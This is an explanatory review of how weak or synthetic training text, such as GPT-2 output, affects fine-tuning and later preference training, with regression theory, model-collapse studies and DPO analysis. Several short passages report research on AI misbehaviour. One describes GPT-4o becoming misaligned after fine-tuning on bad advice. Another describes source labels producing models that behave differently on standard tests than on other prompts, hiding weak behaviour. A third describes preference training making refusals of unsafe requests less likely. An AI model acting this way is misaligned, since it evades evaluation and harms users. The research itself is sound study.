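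How much low-quality text fine-tuning tolerates also depends on the length of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learn the narrow task before they become misaligned, so stopping early can avoid most of the misalignment. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

It is unclear whether GPT-2's text could have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues generated their bad advice by telling a strong model to be wrong, so the answers are fluent, on topic and wrong in a consistent way, which gives the student a character to imitate. GPT-2's mistakes are not consistent in this way. However, Wang and colleagues also saw GPT-4o become mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless human-written text, so misalignment may not require bad intent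 in the training data.

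## Mixing the two kinds of text, training on them in sequence, or labelling them

A developer with both good and weak text can shuffle them together, as researchers did in the fine-tuning sweeps. The developer can also train on the weak text first and the good text second, or label each example with its source. The theory behind these choices uses models much simpler than language models, and most of the experiments train small models on next-token prediction instead of fine-tuning an assistant. Even so, the theory distinguishes the errors that more data removes from the errors that remain.

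### The error that a fixed mixture leaves

In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) studied students that predict a number as a weighted sum of their inputs. The good and synthetic examples have the same kind of inputs, but the synthetic labels follow different weights, as they would if a biased generator had answered real questions. The student trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts its weights a little after each example. If synthetic examples make up a fixed share $p$ of a shuffled training set, the student's error on the real task levels off above zero as the developer adds more examples. The remaining error is proportional to $p^2$ times the squared mismatch between the two sets of weights.

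A single input is enough to show why. Suppose the real label is $wx$ plus noise and the synthetic label is $(w+\delta)x$ plus noise, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant due to the noise, a student with weight $v$ has an average loss of

$$\tfrac12\left[(1-p)(v-w)^2+p(v-w-\delta)^2\right]$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$(1-p)(v-w)+p(v-w-\delta)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=w+p\delta$$

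The best fit to the mixture therefore lies between the two sources. Its excess risk, which is its loss on the real task minus that of the correct weight, is

$$\tfrac12(v-w)^2=\tfrac12\,p^2\delta^2$$

This result doesn't depend on the number of examples. The excess risk from random label noise does shrink towards zero as examples are added, because errors that average zero push $v$ up about as often as down. With a noise variance of 1 and no synthetic data, the expected excess risk after $n$ examples is about $1/(2n)$. The table compares the two kinds of error for $\delta=1$.

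| Low-quality share | Best-fit weight | Excess risk with unlimited data | Good but noisy examples that give the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $w+0.01$ | 0.00005 | 10,000 |
| 10% | $w+0.1$ | 0.005 | 100 |
| 20% | $w+0.2$ | 0.02 | 25 |
| 50% | $w+0.5$ | 0.125 | 4 |

With a 10% share of biased labels, a student with unlimited data does no better than one with 100 good examples and noisy labels.

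GPT-2's text contains both random and systematic errors. If GPT-2 gives a different wrong birth date each time, those errors are closer to noise. It also tends to follow a request with another request, which is a consistent bias that training on more of the same kind of text only reinforces.

### What "strong model collapse" means

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, had already derived the $p^2$ term for regression solved exactly, without SGD. For a student with $d$ weights and many more examples, $n$, they found a test error of about

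$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, and $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic labels are from the real ones. (They don't halve the squared error, so their values are twice those in the table.)

They warn in their abstract that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%. "Collapse" means that adding data eventually stops helping, which is much milder than a model becoming useless. The formula has no threshold, since any fixed share of synthetic data leaves some error. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, a 1% share leaves an error of 0.0001. The noise term falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per weight, so the synthetic share makes little difference for smaller training sets.

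The formula also shows why the same share of synthetic text can help one student and harm another. With $\sigma^2=1$, $c^2=0.25$ and 10 good examples per weight, the error is about 0.10. Adding 2.5 synthetic examples per weight, a 20% share, lowers it to about 0.09, because the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias. With 1,000 good examples per weight instead, the error starts at 0.001, and adding the same share raises it to about 0.011. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern. A little synthetic data can lower the test loss when real data is scarce, but any amount raises it when real data is plentiful. The question-answering results of Zhu and colleagues also fit this pattern.

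Giving the synthetic examples less weight in the loss doesn't remove the remaining error. In the one-input example, giving them a total weight of $\alpha$ replaces $p$ with $\alpha$ in the formula. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that, with enough real data, the best weight approaches zero, which amounts to discarding the synthetic text.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested mixtures with GPT-2. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on BabiStories, a set of 2.2 million simple children's stories written by a larger model, and then had it write new stories from the same prompts. They trained GPT-2 students on mixtures of these new stories and the originals. Even moderate shares of GPT-2's stories slowed the students' improvement as the amount of training text grew. The researchers expected the loss to level off eventually, but they observed only the slowdown. The generator had learned from the target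 stories and wrote coherently, so the mismatch between its stories and the originals was small. The mismatch would be much larger for an ordinary GPT-2 answering instructions.

The $p^2$ rule probably understates the risk of small shares for an assistant. In the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, the rule applies when examples greatly outnumber weights. Fine-tuning usually involves far more weights than examples, and the extra error is then roughly proportional to $p$.

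A language model can learn both styles and produce each some of the time, whereas a regression student has only one weight per input and so has to compromise between the sources. For an ideal student that matches the mixture, cutting the share of weak-model text from 20% to 10% reduces the number of weak answers by half, not the three quarters that the regression formula would imply.

### Training on weak text first

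Li and Zou also analysed training in two stages, first on $M$ synthetic examples and then on $N$ real ones. If both numbers grow while the synthetic share stays fixed, the student's error on the real task approaches zero. The synthetic examples only determine the student's starting point for the second stage, and training on real examples gradually removes their influence.

In Li and Zou's one-dimensional version, $x$ is always 1 or −1, and each real example shrinks the student's average distance from the correct weight by a factor of $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\gamma=0.01$, about 37% of the starting distance remains after 100 real examples and 0.7% after 500. A developer with few good examples may therefore be unable to remove a bias from the first stage.

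The order matters. If the weak text came last, and there was enough of it, the same process would move the student towards $w+\delta$. For $\delta=1$, the excess risk would approach 0.5, 100 times that of a 10% mixture.

Avoiding the permanent error is not in itself a reason to use weak text, since a student trained only on good text avoids it too. The weak text has to improve the starting point. In the one-dimensional case, Li and Zou show that a first stage of $M$ synthetic examples lowers the expected error exactly when

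$$\delta^2+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{M}<(w_0-w)^2$$

Here $w_0$ is the student's weight before any training and $\sigma_s^2$ is the noise variance of the synthetic labels. The comparison student starts at $w_0$ and trains on the same real examples in the same way.

Suppose the student starts at a distance of 2 from the correct weight, with $\delta=1$ and $\sigma_s^2=30$. The first stage then helps if it has more than 10 synthetic examples. If the student starts at a distance of 0.5 instead, no number of synthetic examples helps, because $\delta^2$ is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.25.

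The condition requires the synthetic source to be closer to the target than the student already is, which gives a precise definition of quality relative to the student. Most coherent text would probably meet this condition for a student with random starting parameters. A current pretrained model already answers questions much better than GPT-2, so GPT-2's answers would usually not meet it.

GPT-2's text is more likely to pass when the task is narrow and unfamiliar to the student. Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions and the grammar-correction pairs were both for tasks of this kind, and both helped when training ended with the best human examples.

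### Experiments with DistilGPT-2

Li and Zou tested both methods on language models, using text from DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of the smallest GPT-2. They prompted it with 32-token openings from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept only its 256-token continuations. The students were small Transformers that presumably started from random parameters and trained on next-token prediction, with no instruction tuning. Li and Zou measured the students' loss on real Wikipedia text.

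The main student had 16.1 million parameters and trained for up to 24,000 steps, or about 393 million tokens. Synthetic text made up 0, 30, 60 or 90% of the total. When the real and synthetic text were shuffled together, the loss stayed above that of a student trained only on real text, especially when the synthetic share was high. Training on the synthetic text first narrowed the gap, and at large training budgets the loss came closer to that of the real-only student.

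Synthetic text replaced real text in this experiment, so the real-only student trained on more real text than the others. Of the other students' 24,000 steps, 21,600 (90%) used synthetic text and 2,400 used real text. The two-stage student did fairly well considering how little real text it had, but the result gives no reason to replace available good text with DistilGPT-2's.

In a second experiment, Li and Zou kept the real text fixed and added synthetic text before it. They generated three synthetic sets with different sampling settings and trained students on about 25, 50, 100 or 200 million tokens. They then reset the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the model's weights, and trained on up to 50 million real tokens. The table shows each student's loss relative to that of a student trained only on the same real text.

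| Synthetic text | Temperature | Nucleus threshold | Length of real opening | Loss after training on real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0.9 | 95% | 32 tokens | Lower, and more so with more synthetic text |
| Medium quality | 1.5 | 95% | 32 tokens | Somewhat lower at the larger synthetic budgets |
| Low quality | 4.0 | None | 4 tokens | Higher |

The low-quality text hurt the student even after later training on real text. In theory, enough real text would have removed the effect, but the 50 million tokens in this experiment did not. A developer with a small set of good answers therefore can't assume that training on them last will undo the harm from earlier training on low-quality text.

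However, these labels don't correspond to GPT-2's usual strengths and weaknesses. A temperature of 4 makes token choice so random that the text was probably close to gibberish. The "high-quality" set was DistilGPT-2's ordinary output, which helped because the student had no pretraining and only had to learn to continue Wikipedia articles. The same output would be poor training answers for a pretrained student learning to follow instructions. The students that improved had also trained for more steps than the student trained only on real text, which may account for part of the gain.

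In Li and Zou's theory, mixing harms larger students more, because a student with more capacity can fit more of the difference between the two sources. To test this, they compared a 90% synthetic mixture with real text alone for students of 16.1, 30.0 and 51.1 million parameters. The mixture raised the loss of the larger students more at small and intermediate budgets. But the students trained on the mixture again had only a tenth as much real text, and larger students may gain more from extra real text. The comparison doesn't separate that effect from the harm of the synthetic text.

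Dohmatob and colleagues trained students of 124, 166 and 204 million parameters only on stories generated by GPT-2. The larger students had lower loss than the smaller ones below about 10 billion training tokens, but higher loss above about 30 billion. The Pythia results of Du and colleagues don't settle the effect of student size, because each student wrote its own text. The evidence therefore supports no simple rule about that effect.

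### Labelling the source

A label lets the student learn the two sources separately. In the one-input example, let $t$ be 0 for a good example and 1 for a weak one, and let the student predict $(v+ut)x$. The best fit is $v=w$ and $u=\delta$, whatever the share of weak examples. Setting $t$ to 0 when using the model removes the excess risk. Similarly, an ideal language model would match the mixture when the prompts have no labels, but the good source whenever the prompt has the "good" label.

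Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this in pretraining. They trained models with a slightly modified GPT-2 architecture on short biographies of invented people, each giving six facts such as birth date, university and employer. They estimated how much information about these people each model had stored per parameter.

In the main experiment, an eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, and the student saw each useful fact 100 times. The rest came from junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The student stored about 20 times less useful information than it did with the same 100 exposures and no junk, so the junk itself caused the loss. More exposures to the useful facts reduced the loss. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, the student stored 3 times less with 300 exposures and 1.3 times less with 1,000.

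Adding one special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of stored knowledge at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With the token and 300 exposures, the student stored as much as it had with 100 exposures and no junk. The student was never told that the token meant "useful", but it could learn this because the facts after the token were repeated and those elsewhere were not. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses could serve the same purpose in ordinary pretraining data, since some sites contain more reliable information than others.

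The effect also depended on how repetitive the junk was. When the junk described only 1,000 people, again and again, the student stored as much useful information as it did without junk. Thousands of near-identical GPT-2 answers might therefore interfere less with a student's knowledge than thousands of different made-up answers, though they would still teach the student to write that answer.

These results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. The junk was grammatical and had the same form as the useful text, and the experiment measured stored facts rather than answer quality. In SFT, a developer could add a line such as "Source: curated" to the prompts of good examples, and later add it to every user's request. The model might then give good answers with the label and weak ones without it.

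A label also hides the weak behaviour from ordinary tests without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that models behaved differently on standard questions than on prompts that resembled the bad training data, and labelling creates this kind of split on purpose. The developer would need to test the model with the label, without it, and with prompts that resemble the weak examples.

A developer who knows which examples are weak can also delete them instead of labelling them. Even with the special token, Allen-Zhu and Li's student stored half as much at 100 exposures as it did with no junk. Labelling makes sense only if the weak text contains something the good text lacks, such as examples of a rare task, or if the developer knows where the text came from but not which sources are good.

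### Repeated generations

Everything so far concerns a single round, in which a student trains on a generator's text. "Model collapse" originally referred to a longer process that Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023, where each model trains on the previous model's output. A developer who trains a student on GPT-2's text enters this process only if the student then writes the next training set.

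In the regression theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, each generation of purely synthetic training adds its own estimation error to the labels it passes on. In the simplest version they analyse, the squared mismatch after ten generations is ten times what it was after one. GPT-2's answers have a large mismatch after a single round because the model's ability is limited, not because small errors have built up.

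Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested repeated training on model-generated text with a 9-million-parameter GPT-2 and Llama 2 models of 12 to 125 million parameters. The first model in each sequence trained on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each later model trained from scratch. When they replaced the previous training set with new synthetic stories, the test loss rose from one generation to the next. By the tenth, GPT-2's stories contained sentences such as "It was other." When they instead added the new stories to the original stories and all the earlier synthetic ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

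The accumulated training set also grew with each generation, so the researchers ran a control in which the purely synthetic set grew at the same rate. The loss still rose, though more slowly. Their analysis of linear regression explains the difference. When data accumulates, the error that generation $i$ adds is proportional to $1/i^2$, and the sum $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ never exceeds 1.65. When a growing synthetic set replaces the old data, the added error is proportional to $1/i$, and that sum has no upper limit.

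Kazdan and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, which makes their experiment the closest to an assistant's training. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset, and then on answers the fine-tuned models had written. The loss on real examples rose over successive rounds when new answers replaced the earlier data, but not when they were added to it. In a third version, the data accumulated but each model trained on a random sample of fixed size. The loss was between those of the other two versions and typically levelled off.

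The two groups use "model collapse" differently, which is why these findings seem to contradict strong model collapse. According to *Position* (2025), Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that keeps growing over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean any lasting damage from a fixed share of synthetic data. Error can stop growing and still be higher than with real data alone. In a regression experiment, Dohmatob and colleagues mixed equal amounts of real and synthetic data for five rounds, and the results were consistently worse than training on the real half alone.

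*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping the original data and adding each round's synthetic data to it prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that other models can still collapse severely. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports that retraining on synthetic data can avoid collapse if a person or a better model checks the data first, because the check adds information from outside the retraining loop. GPT-2 can't add that information by scoring its own answers, so a developer who starts with its text and plans several rounds needs a person or a stronger model to check the data from the first round.

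## What preference training inherits from the fine-tuned model

Preference training can add this kind of outside information, because a person or a stronger model judges the answers. But it adjusts a model that has already learned from the fine-tuning text, and it can use that model in up to four ways, each of which can let weak fine-tuning text affect the result.

### Four roles for the fine-tuned model

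In nearly every recipe, preference training starts from the fine-tuned model's weights, so if a fifth of that model's answers read like GPT-2's, a fifth of the student's answers will too when preference training begins. SFT on false answers may also have damaged the student's knowledge. Preference training restores lost facts slowly when the student wrote both answers in a pair, because learning which one is better adds at most one bit of information.

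The fine-tuned model is usually also the reference model, so the β penalty keeps the student close to the fine-tuned model's behavior, good or bad.

The fine-tuned model often writes the answers that people or other models compare. Suppose a share $p$ of its answers are bad and the developer samples two per prompt. The chance of getting one good and one bad answer is $2p(1-p)$, which is 32% when $p$ is either 20% or 80%. Most of the other pairs contain two good answers when $p$ is 20% and two bad ones when $p$ is 80%. If both answers are bad, the chosen one is only the less bad of the two. When $p$ is 99%, just 2% of pairs contain one good and one bad answer. Sampling eight answers per prompt raises the chance of getting at least one of each to 83% when $p$ is 20% or 80%, but only to 8% when $p$ is 99%.

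Finally, the reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. If SFT has blurred the difference between true and false statements in the model's internal representations, the reward model may need more comparisons to learn that difference. This effect is plausible, but a developer can avoid it by using a separate judge. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) used one to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find security flaws in code.

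Li, Yu and Wang compared DPO with two methods that give the fine-tuned model fewer roles. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT loss and has no reference model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO normally has a β penalty, but they set β to zero. The table shows which roles remain in each recipe.

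| Recipe | Starting weights | Reference model | Source of answers | Start of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | Often |
| DPO, standard recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No reward model |
| DPO on public preference pairs | Yes | Yes | No | No reward model |
| ORPO, as Li, Yu and Wang used it | Yes | No | Usually a stronger model | No reward model |
| GRPO, as Li, Yu and Wang used it | Yes | No | Yes, at first | No, a separate judge |

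### What DPO would reach with unlimited training

Pan and colleagues derived the model that minimises the DPO loss for a given set of pairs:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ is how often the answer $y$ appears as the chosen answer to the prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y\mid x)$ is how often it appears as the rejected one. The symbol $\propto$ means the right-hand side must still be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

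The reference model's probabilities are a multiplying factor in the result, so its tendencies carry over unless the preference pairs counteract them. Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, an answer that is equally common among the chosen and rejected answers keeps the weight it had in the reference model. If an answer is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, its weight doubles when β is 1 and grows by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, when β is 0.1.

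If β is 1 and the reference model writes all the rejected answers, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the best student reproduces the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues point out that the quality of the chosen answers then limits the quality of the student. If training reached the optimum, the fine-tuned model's bad habits would disappear completely.

For an estimate of how much a student inherits, it is easier to start from the standard result for the penalised reward problem, in which the best student's probability for an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Suppose there are only two kinds of answer, and every good answer has a reward that is higher by $\Delta$ than that of every bad one. If the fine-tuned model gives bad answers a share $p$ of the time, the new share $p'$ satisfies

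$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

Preference training therefore multiplies the odds of a bad answer by a fixed factor. With $\Delta/\beta=2$, the factor is about 0.135. If 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers are bad, the odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.034, which leaves 3.3% bad. If 80% are bad, the odds fall from 4 to 0.54, and 35.1% are still bad after training. The table gives the remaining share for other values.

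| Bad answers after SFT | $\Delta/\beta=1$ | $\Delta/\beta=2$ | $\Delta/\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 8.4% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 59.5% | 35.1% | 6.8% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 72.0% | 25.8% |

The same preference training can thus nearly eliminate bad answers in a student that starts with few of them, but leave most of them in a student that starts with many. A student that starts with 80% bad answers would need $\Delta/\beta$ to be about 4.8 to get down to 3.3%, while a student that starts with 20% needs only 2.

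### Why real training may fall short of the formula

A value of 2 for $\Delta/\beta$ is modest. According to Pan and colleagues, developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. With β at 0.1, a value of 2 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2, so labelers prefer the good answer only 55% of the time. If they prefer it 88% of the time, the gap is 2 and $\Delta/\beta$ is 20. The formula then predicts that almost no bad answers remain, even if 99% of answers were bad before.

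Real students don't reach this optimum because developers usually make only a few passes through the pairs with a small learning rate. Li, Yu and Wang, for example, used a learning rate for DPO that was a tenth of their SFT rate. The table is therefore more useful if $\Delta/\beta$ stands for the shift that training actually achieved, which a developer can estimate by sampling answers before and after training.

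The calculation also assumes that the bad share is the same for every prompt. The effects of weak text are much harder to repair when it fills one category than when the same amount is spread across all of them. Suppose a fifth of users' prompts ask for poems, GPT-2 wrote nearly all the poems in the fine-tuning set, and the student's answers are bad 96% of the time on these prompts and 1% of the time on the rest. The overall share is still 20%. With $\Delta/\beta=2$, preference training reduces the share on poems only to 76% and the overall share to 15%, compared with 3.3% when the bad answers are spread evenly.

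Pan and colleagues' own formula instead assumes that the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws. In the standard recipe they are not independent, because a labeler selects the chosen answer by comparing it with the rejected one. If half of the fine-tuned model's answers are bad, β is 1 and the reward gap is 2, the formula based on $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ gives a final share of bad answers of 16.7%, while the true minimum of the loss is at 11.9%. In this example, the formula correctly predicts a reduction in bad answers but understates its size.

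In the same paper, Pan and colleagues also prove that a step of DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if that answer never appears in the pairs. If this held in practice, a student fine-tuned on weak text could keep giving poor answers even after DPO. It would seldom write good answers, so pairs sampled from it would seldom contain them, and DPO could not make those missing answers more common.

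The proof assumes that training can adjust the student's probability for each answer independently. But a neural network computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so making "The capital is Canberra" more likely will usually make "Canberra is the capital" more likely too, even if the second sentence is in none of the pairs. Without this effect, preference training would be of little use, because almost every answer a user receives is absent from the training set. The probabilities of all possible answers also have to add up to 1, so changing those in the pairs generally changes others. As the theorem shows, the loss contains no direct push towards absent answers. Whether they become more or less likely depends on how the network represents them.

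### How chosen answers can become less likely

The DPO loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment (2024)* calls this likelihood displacement and traces it to pairs whose two answers are very similar. In the worst cases, the lost probability shifts to answers with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less likely to refuse them.

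For example, suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the student has three possible answers: "Canberra", "Probably Canberra" and "I don't know". Labelers slightly prefer the modest tone, so they choose "Probably Canberra" and reject "Canberra". Suppose also that the student represents how strongly each answer hedges, with scores of 1 for "Canberra", 2 for "Probably Canberra" and 5 for "I don't know". The chosen and rejected answers differ only in hedging, so training increases the weight the student gives it. Increasing this weight by $t$ multiplies the odds of each answer by $e^{t}$ for every point of hedging. With $t=0.5$, the probabilities change as follows.

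| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" (rejected) | 40% | 15.8% |
| "Probably Canberra" (chosen) | 40% | 26.0% |
| "I don't know" (not in the pair) | 20% | 58.2% |

The student now ranks the pair correctly and the DPO loss is lower, but the chosen answer's probability has fallen by a third, and that probability has moved to an answer no labeler saw.

The outcome depends on how much probability the fine-tuned model gave to the third answer, "I don't know". If that answer had started at 5%, with the rest split evenly between the other two, the same step would have raised the chosen answer slightly, from 47.5% to 48.1%. Habits left over from weak SFT text could have the same effect as the third answer. If the fine-tuned model still puts 20% of its probability on replies that drift from the question, those replies could gain the probability that the answers in the preference pairs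 lose. This is an inference from the example, not a measured effect.

*Unintentional Unalignment* proposes the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which uses the model's internal representations to find the pairs that contribute most to displacement. Filtering out pairs with high length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. The paper recommends pairs with clearly distinct answers, but two samples from the same fine-tuned model are often alike, particularly if SFT has made its answers uniform. A developer can detect displacement by recording the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately during training, since the loss alone doesn't reveal it.

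### Longer and cleaner SFT before preference training

The direct way to test for inheritance is to fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on texts of different quality, give them all the same preference training, and check whether the models still differ. TuluTalk, the filtered mixture that beat its two sources in SFT, would suit this test, but Djuhera and colleagues limit their main comparison to SFT. TuluTalk's lead in that comparison was so narrow that small differences in later training could easily reverse it.

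Li, Yu and Wang came closer, although they mainly varied the length of SFT, using Qwen3-4B as the student. Their dataset pairs C and C++ code that has a known security flaw with the version programmers fixed. The student gets credit for a pair only if it finds the flaw in the first version and recognises that the second doesn't have it. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the analyses for SFT, and another large model acted as a judge and removed those that misidentified the flaw. For DPO, the fine-tuned student wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the same judge sorted them into chosen and rejected.

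More SFT before preference training gave better results here. Starting from five epochs of SFT instead of one raised the final score by a relative 34.9% with DPO and 14.5% with ORPO. ORPO scored higher than DPO after one epoch of SFT but lower after five. General-purpose recipes often fine-tune for only one or two epochs before DPO, to keep the student close to the model that wrote the answers.

Li, Yu and Wang conclude that DPO depends more than ORPO on a good fine-tuned model. This may be because the DPO recipe uses the fine-tuned student as the starting point, the reference model and the source of preference pairs, whereas ORPO has no reference model and typically uses pairs from a stronger model. Another possible explanation is that ORPO's loss includes an SFT term, which can make up for a short SFT stage beforehand. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations or show which of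 the student's three roles matters most for DPO.

The table shows the final scores as a percentage of code pairs. The last two rows are for the same student trained with two earlier recipes.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.45 | 22.23 |
| SFT | 14.95 | 34.62 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 15.13 | 36.24 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.94 | 40.30 |
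| SFT, then GRPO | 21.08 | 47.01 |
| R2Vul recipe, with ORPO | 5.36 | 25.99 |
| ReVD recipe, with a form of DPO | 4.63 | 23.25 |

If the DPO model in the table started from five epochs of SFT, the 34.9% gain implies a score of about 12.6 for DPO after one epoch of SFT. This is below the 14.95 that SFT reached alone, so DPO did not make up for a short SFT stage on this task.

The last two rows relate more directly to the quality of the SFT text. R2Vul and ReVD build their SFT data by rationalization, in which the generator sees the correct diagnosis and writes an analysis that leads to it. The analyses are usually right, but they draw on information that the student won't have. When Li, Yu and Wang fine-tuned students on such text, the students invented flaw types and identification numbers unrelated to the code they were given. SFT on the judged analyses scored 201.7% higher, which implies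 a score of about 5 for SFT on rationalized text.

Both recipes add preference training, and the resulting students scored 5.36 and 4.63, about what SFT on rationalized text alone would give and below the untrained model. Li, Yu and Wang attribute this to the SFT data. The recipes also differ from theirs in other ways, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it is a clear case of preference training failing to repair a fine-tuned model. It also shows that a strong generator can write harmful training text, since DeepSeek-R1's rationalized analyses were fluent and mostly correct, yet training on them still led the student to make things up.

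### SFT and DPO with GPT-2 as the student

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, ran both supervised fine-tuning and preference training on the smallest GPT-2. GPT-2 is the student in this study, and people wrote almost all of its training text. Each setting has only one training run. The code repository is named "cs224n_project", so this was probably a project for a Stanford course.

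The main task was to decide whether two Quora questions have the same meaning. The training set has 283,011 pairs, and the development set has 40,430. DPO used the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one.

| Training | Best accuracy on the development set |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

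The best combination beat SFT alone by 0.18 points, or about 73 questions out of 40,430. Feng and Yang chose the best epoch of each run on this same development set and describe the differences as too small to treat as statistically significant. Still, as in the code experiment, more SFT before DPO gave a slightly better result.

The surprise is that DPO did almost as well with no SFT at all. Feng and Yang suggest that the preference signal closely resembles the supervised one, and their formulas support an even stronger claim. The DPO loss that they print leaves out the reference model:

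$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P(y_w\mid x)-\log P(y_l\mid x)]\big)$$

With only two labels, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between the student's raw scores, $z_w-z_l$. The SFT loss, $-\log P(y_w\mid x)$, therefore equals $-\log\sigma(z_w-z_l)$, and the printed DPO loss equals $-\log\sigma(\beta(z_w-z_l))$. The losses differ only in the factor β. If the code follows the formula, the DPO-only run was ordinary supervised training with rescaled scores, so its success doesn't show that preference training can replace SFT for an assistant. Without a reference model, the experiment also can't show what a student inherits from a fine-tuned model used as the reference.

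The paper also reports results for a student trained with LoRA, which scored 87.70 after SFT and 88.48 after DPO. It gained more from DPO than the fully trained student, but it finished well below the fully trained student's score before DPO. This fits the odds formula, in which a student with more errors has more to gain but still ends up behind. However, LoRA also restricted the student during DPO, so its weaker start may not be the only reason it finished behind.

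In the second task, GPT-2 continued Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. This is closer to writing answers, but the training set contained only 131 poems. In each pair, the chosen continuation was Shakespeare's and the rejected one came from the student. Feng and Yang measured overlap with the original using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that counts shared sequences of characters. DPO raised the score by 0.19 with 97 pairs from the sonnets used in SFT, and by 0.28 with 65 pairs from sonnets the student had not been trained on. A set of 325 pairs made from the same 65 prompts brought no improvement.

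These gains are about as large as the variation from random sampling. When Feng and Yang sampled from the fine-tuned student with 20 random seeds, the scores averaged 41.86, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The best score after DPO was 41.94. Neither task provides good evidence that DPO improved GPT-2.

Preference training may also add little after excellent SFT data. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), Sencar, Beka and colleagues describe how seven scholars spent about a year writing and revising answers that follow Islamic ethical and legal traditions, producing about 2,800 SFT examples and 5,400 preference pairs. Experts then compared models on 150 new prompts in a blind evaluation. They preferred the model trained on the new SFT data in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. When the researchers added the preference data, the experts preferred the resulting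 model in 28.0% of judgements and the SFT-only model in 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The scholars had marked many of the rejected answers in these pairs as unacceptable and had curated the chosen answers. The preference data may therefore have repeated much of what the SFT examples had already taught. The result does not show how much the same pairs would have helped a student that had more to correct because its SFT data was poor.

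### When a higher SFT score leads to a worse final model

So far, a better fine-tuned model has generally led to a better final one, but Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found many exceptions. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first by SFT on worked solutions and then by GRPO, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. The rewards came from checking final answers, so the second stage was reinforcement learning with an answer key, not preference training.

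In one set of runs with Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. For a student based on Qwen3-4B, more SFT examples substantially raised the score after SFT but left the final score unchanged. In some cases, a student with a higher score after SFT ended up considerably worse than a copy of the same model that skipped SFT.

Two practices raised the SFT score without a matching gain later. Training for eight epochs on the same examples gave a better SFT score than training for two, but a visibly worse final result. The other practice was choosing short examples, which are closer to what the student already writes. A student trained on the shortest solutions improved faster during SFT than one trained on a random selection, but finished well behind it after reinforcement learning. Filters that favour text that is easy for the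 student can therefore improve the measured quality of the fine-tuned model and still make it a poorer starting point for later training.

Some repetition helped. In most of the experiments, training for two epochs on half the examples worked better than training for one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

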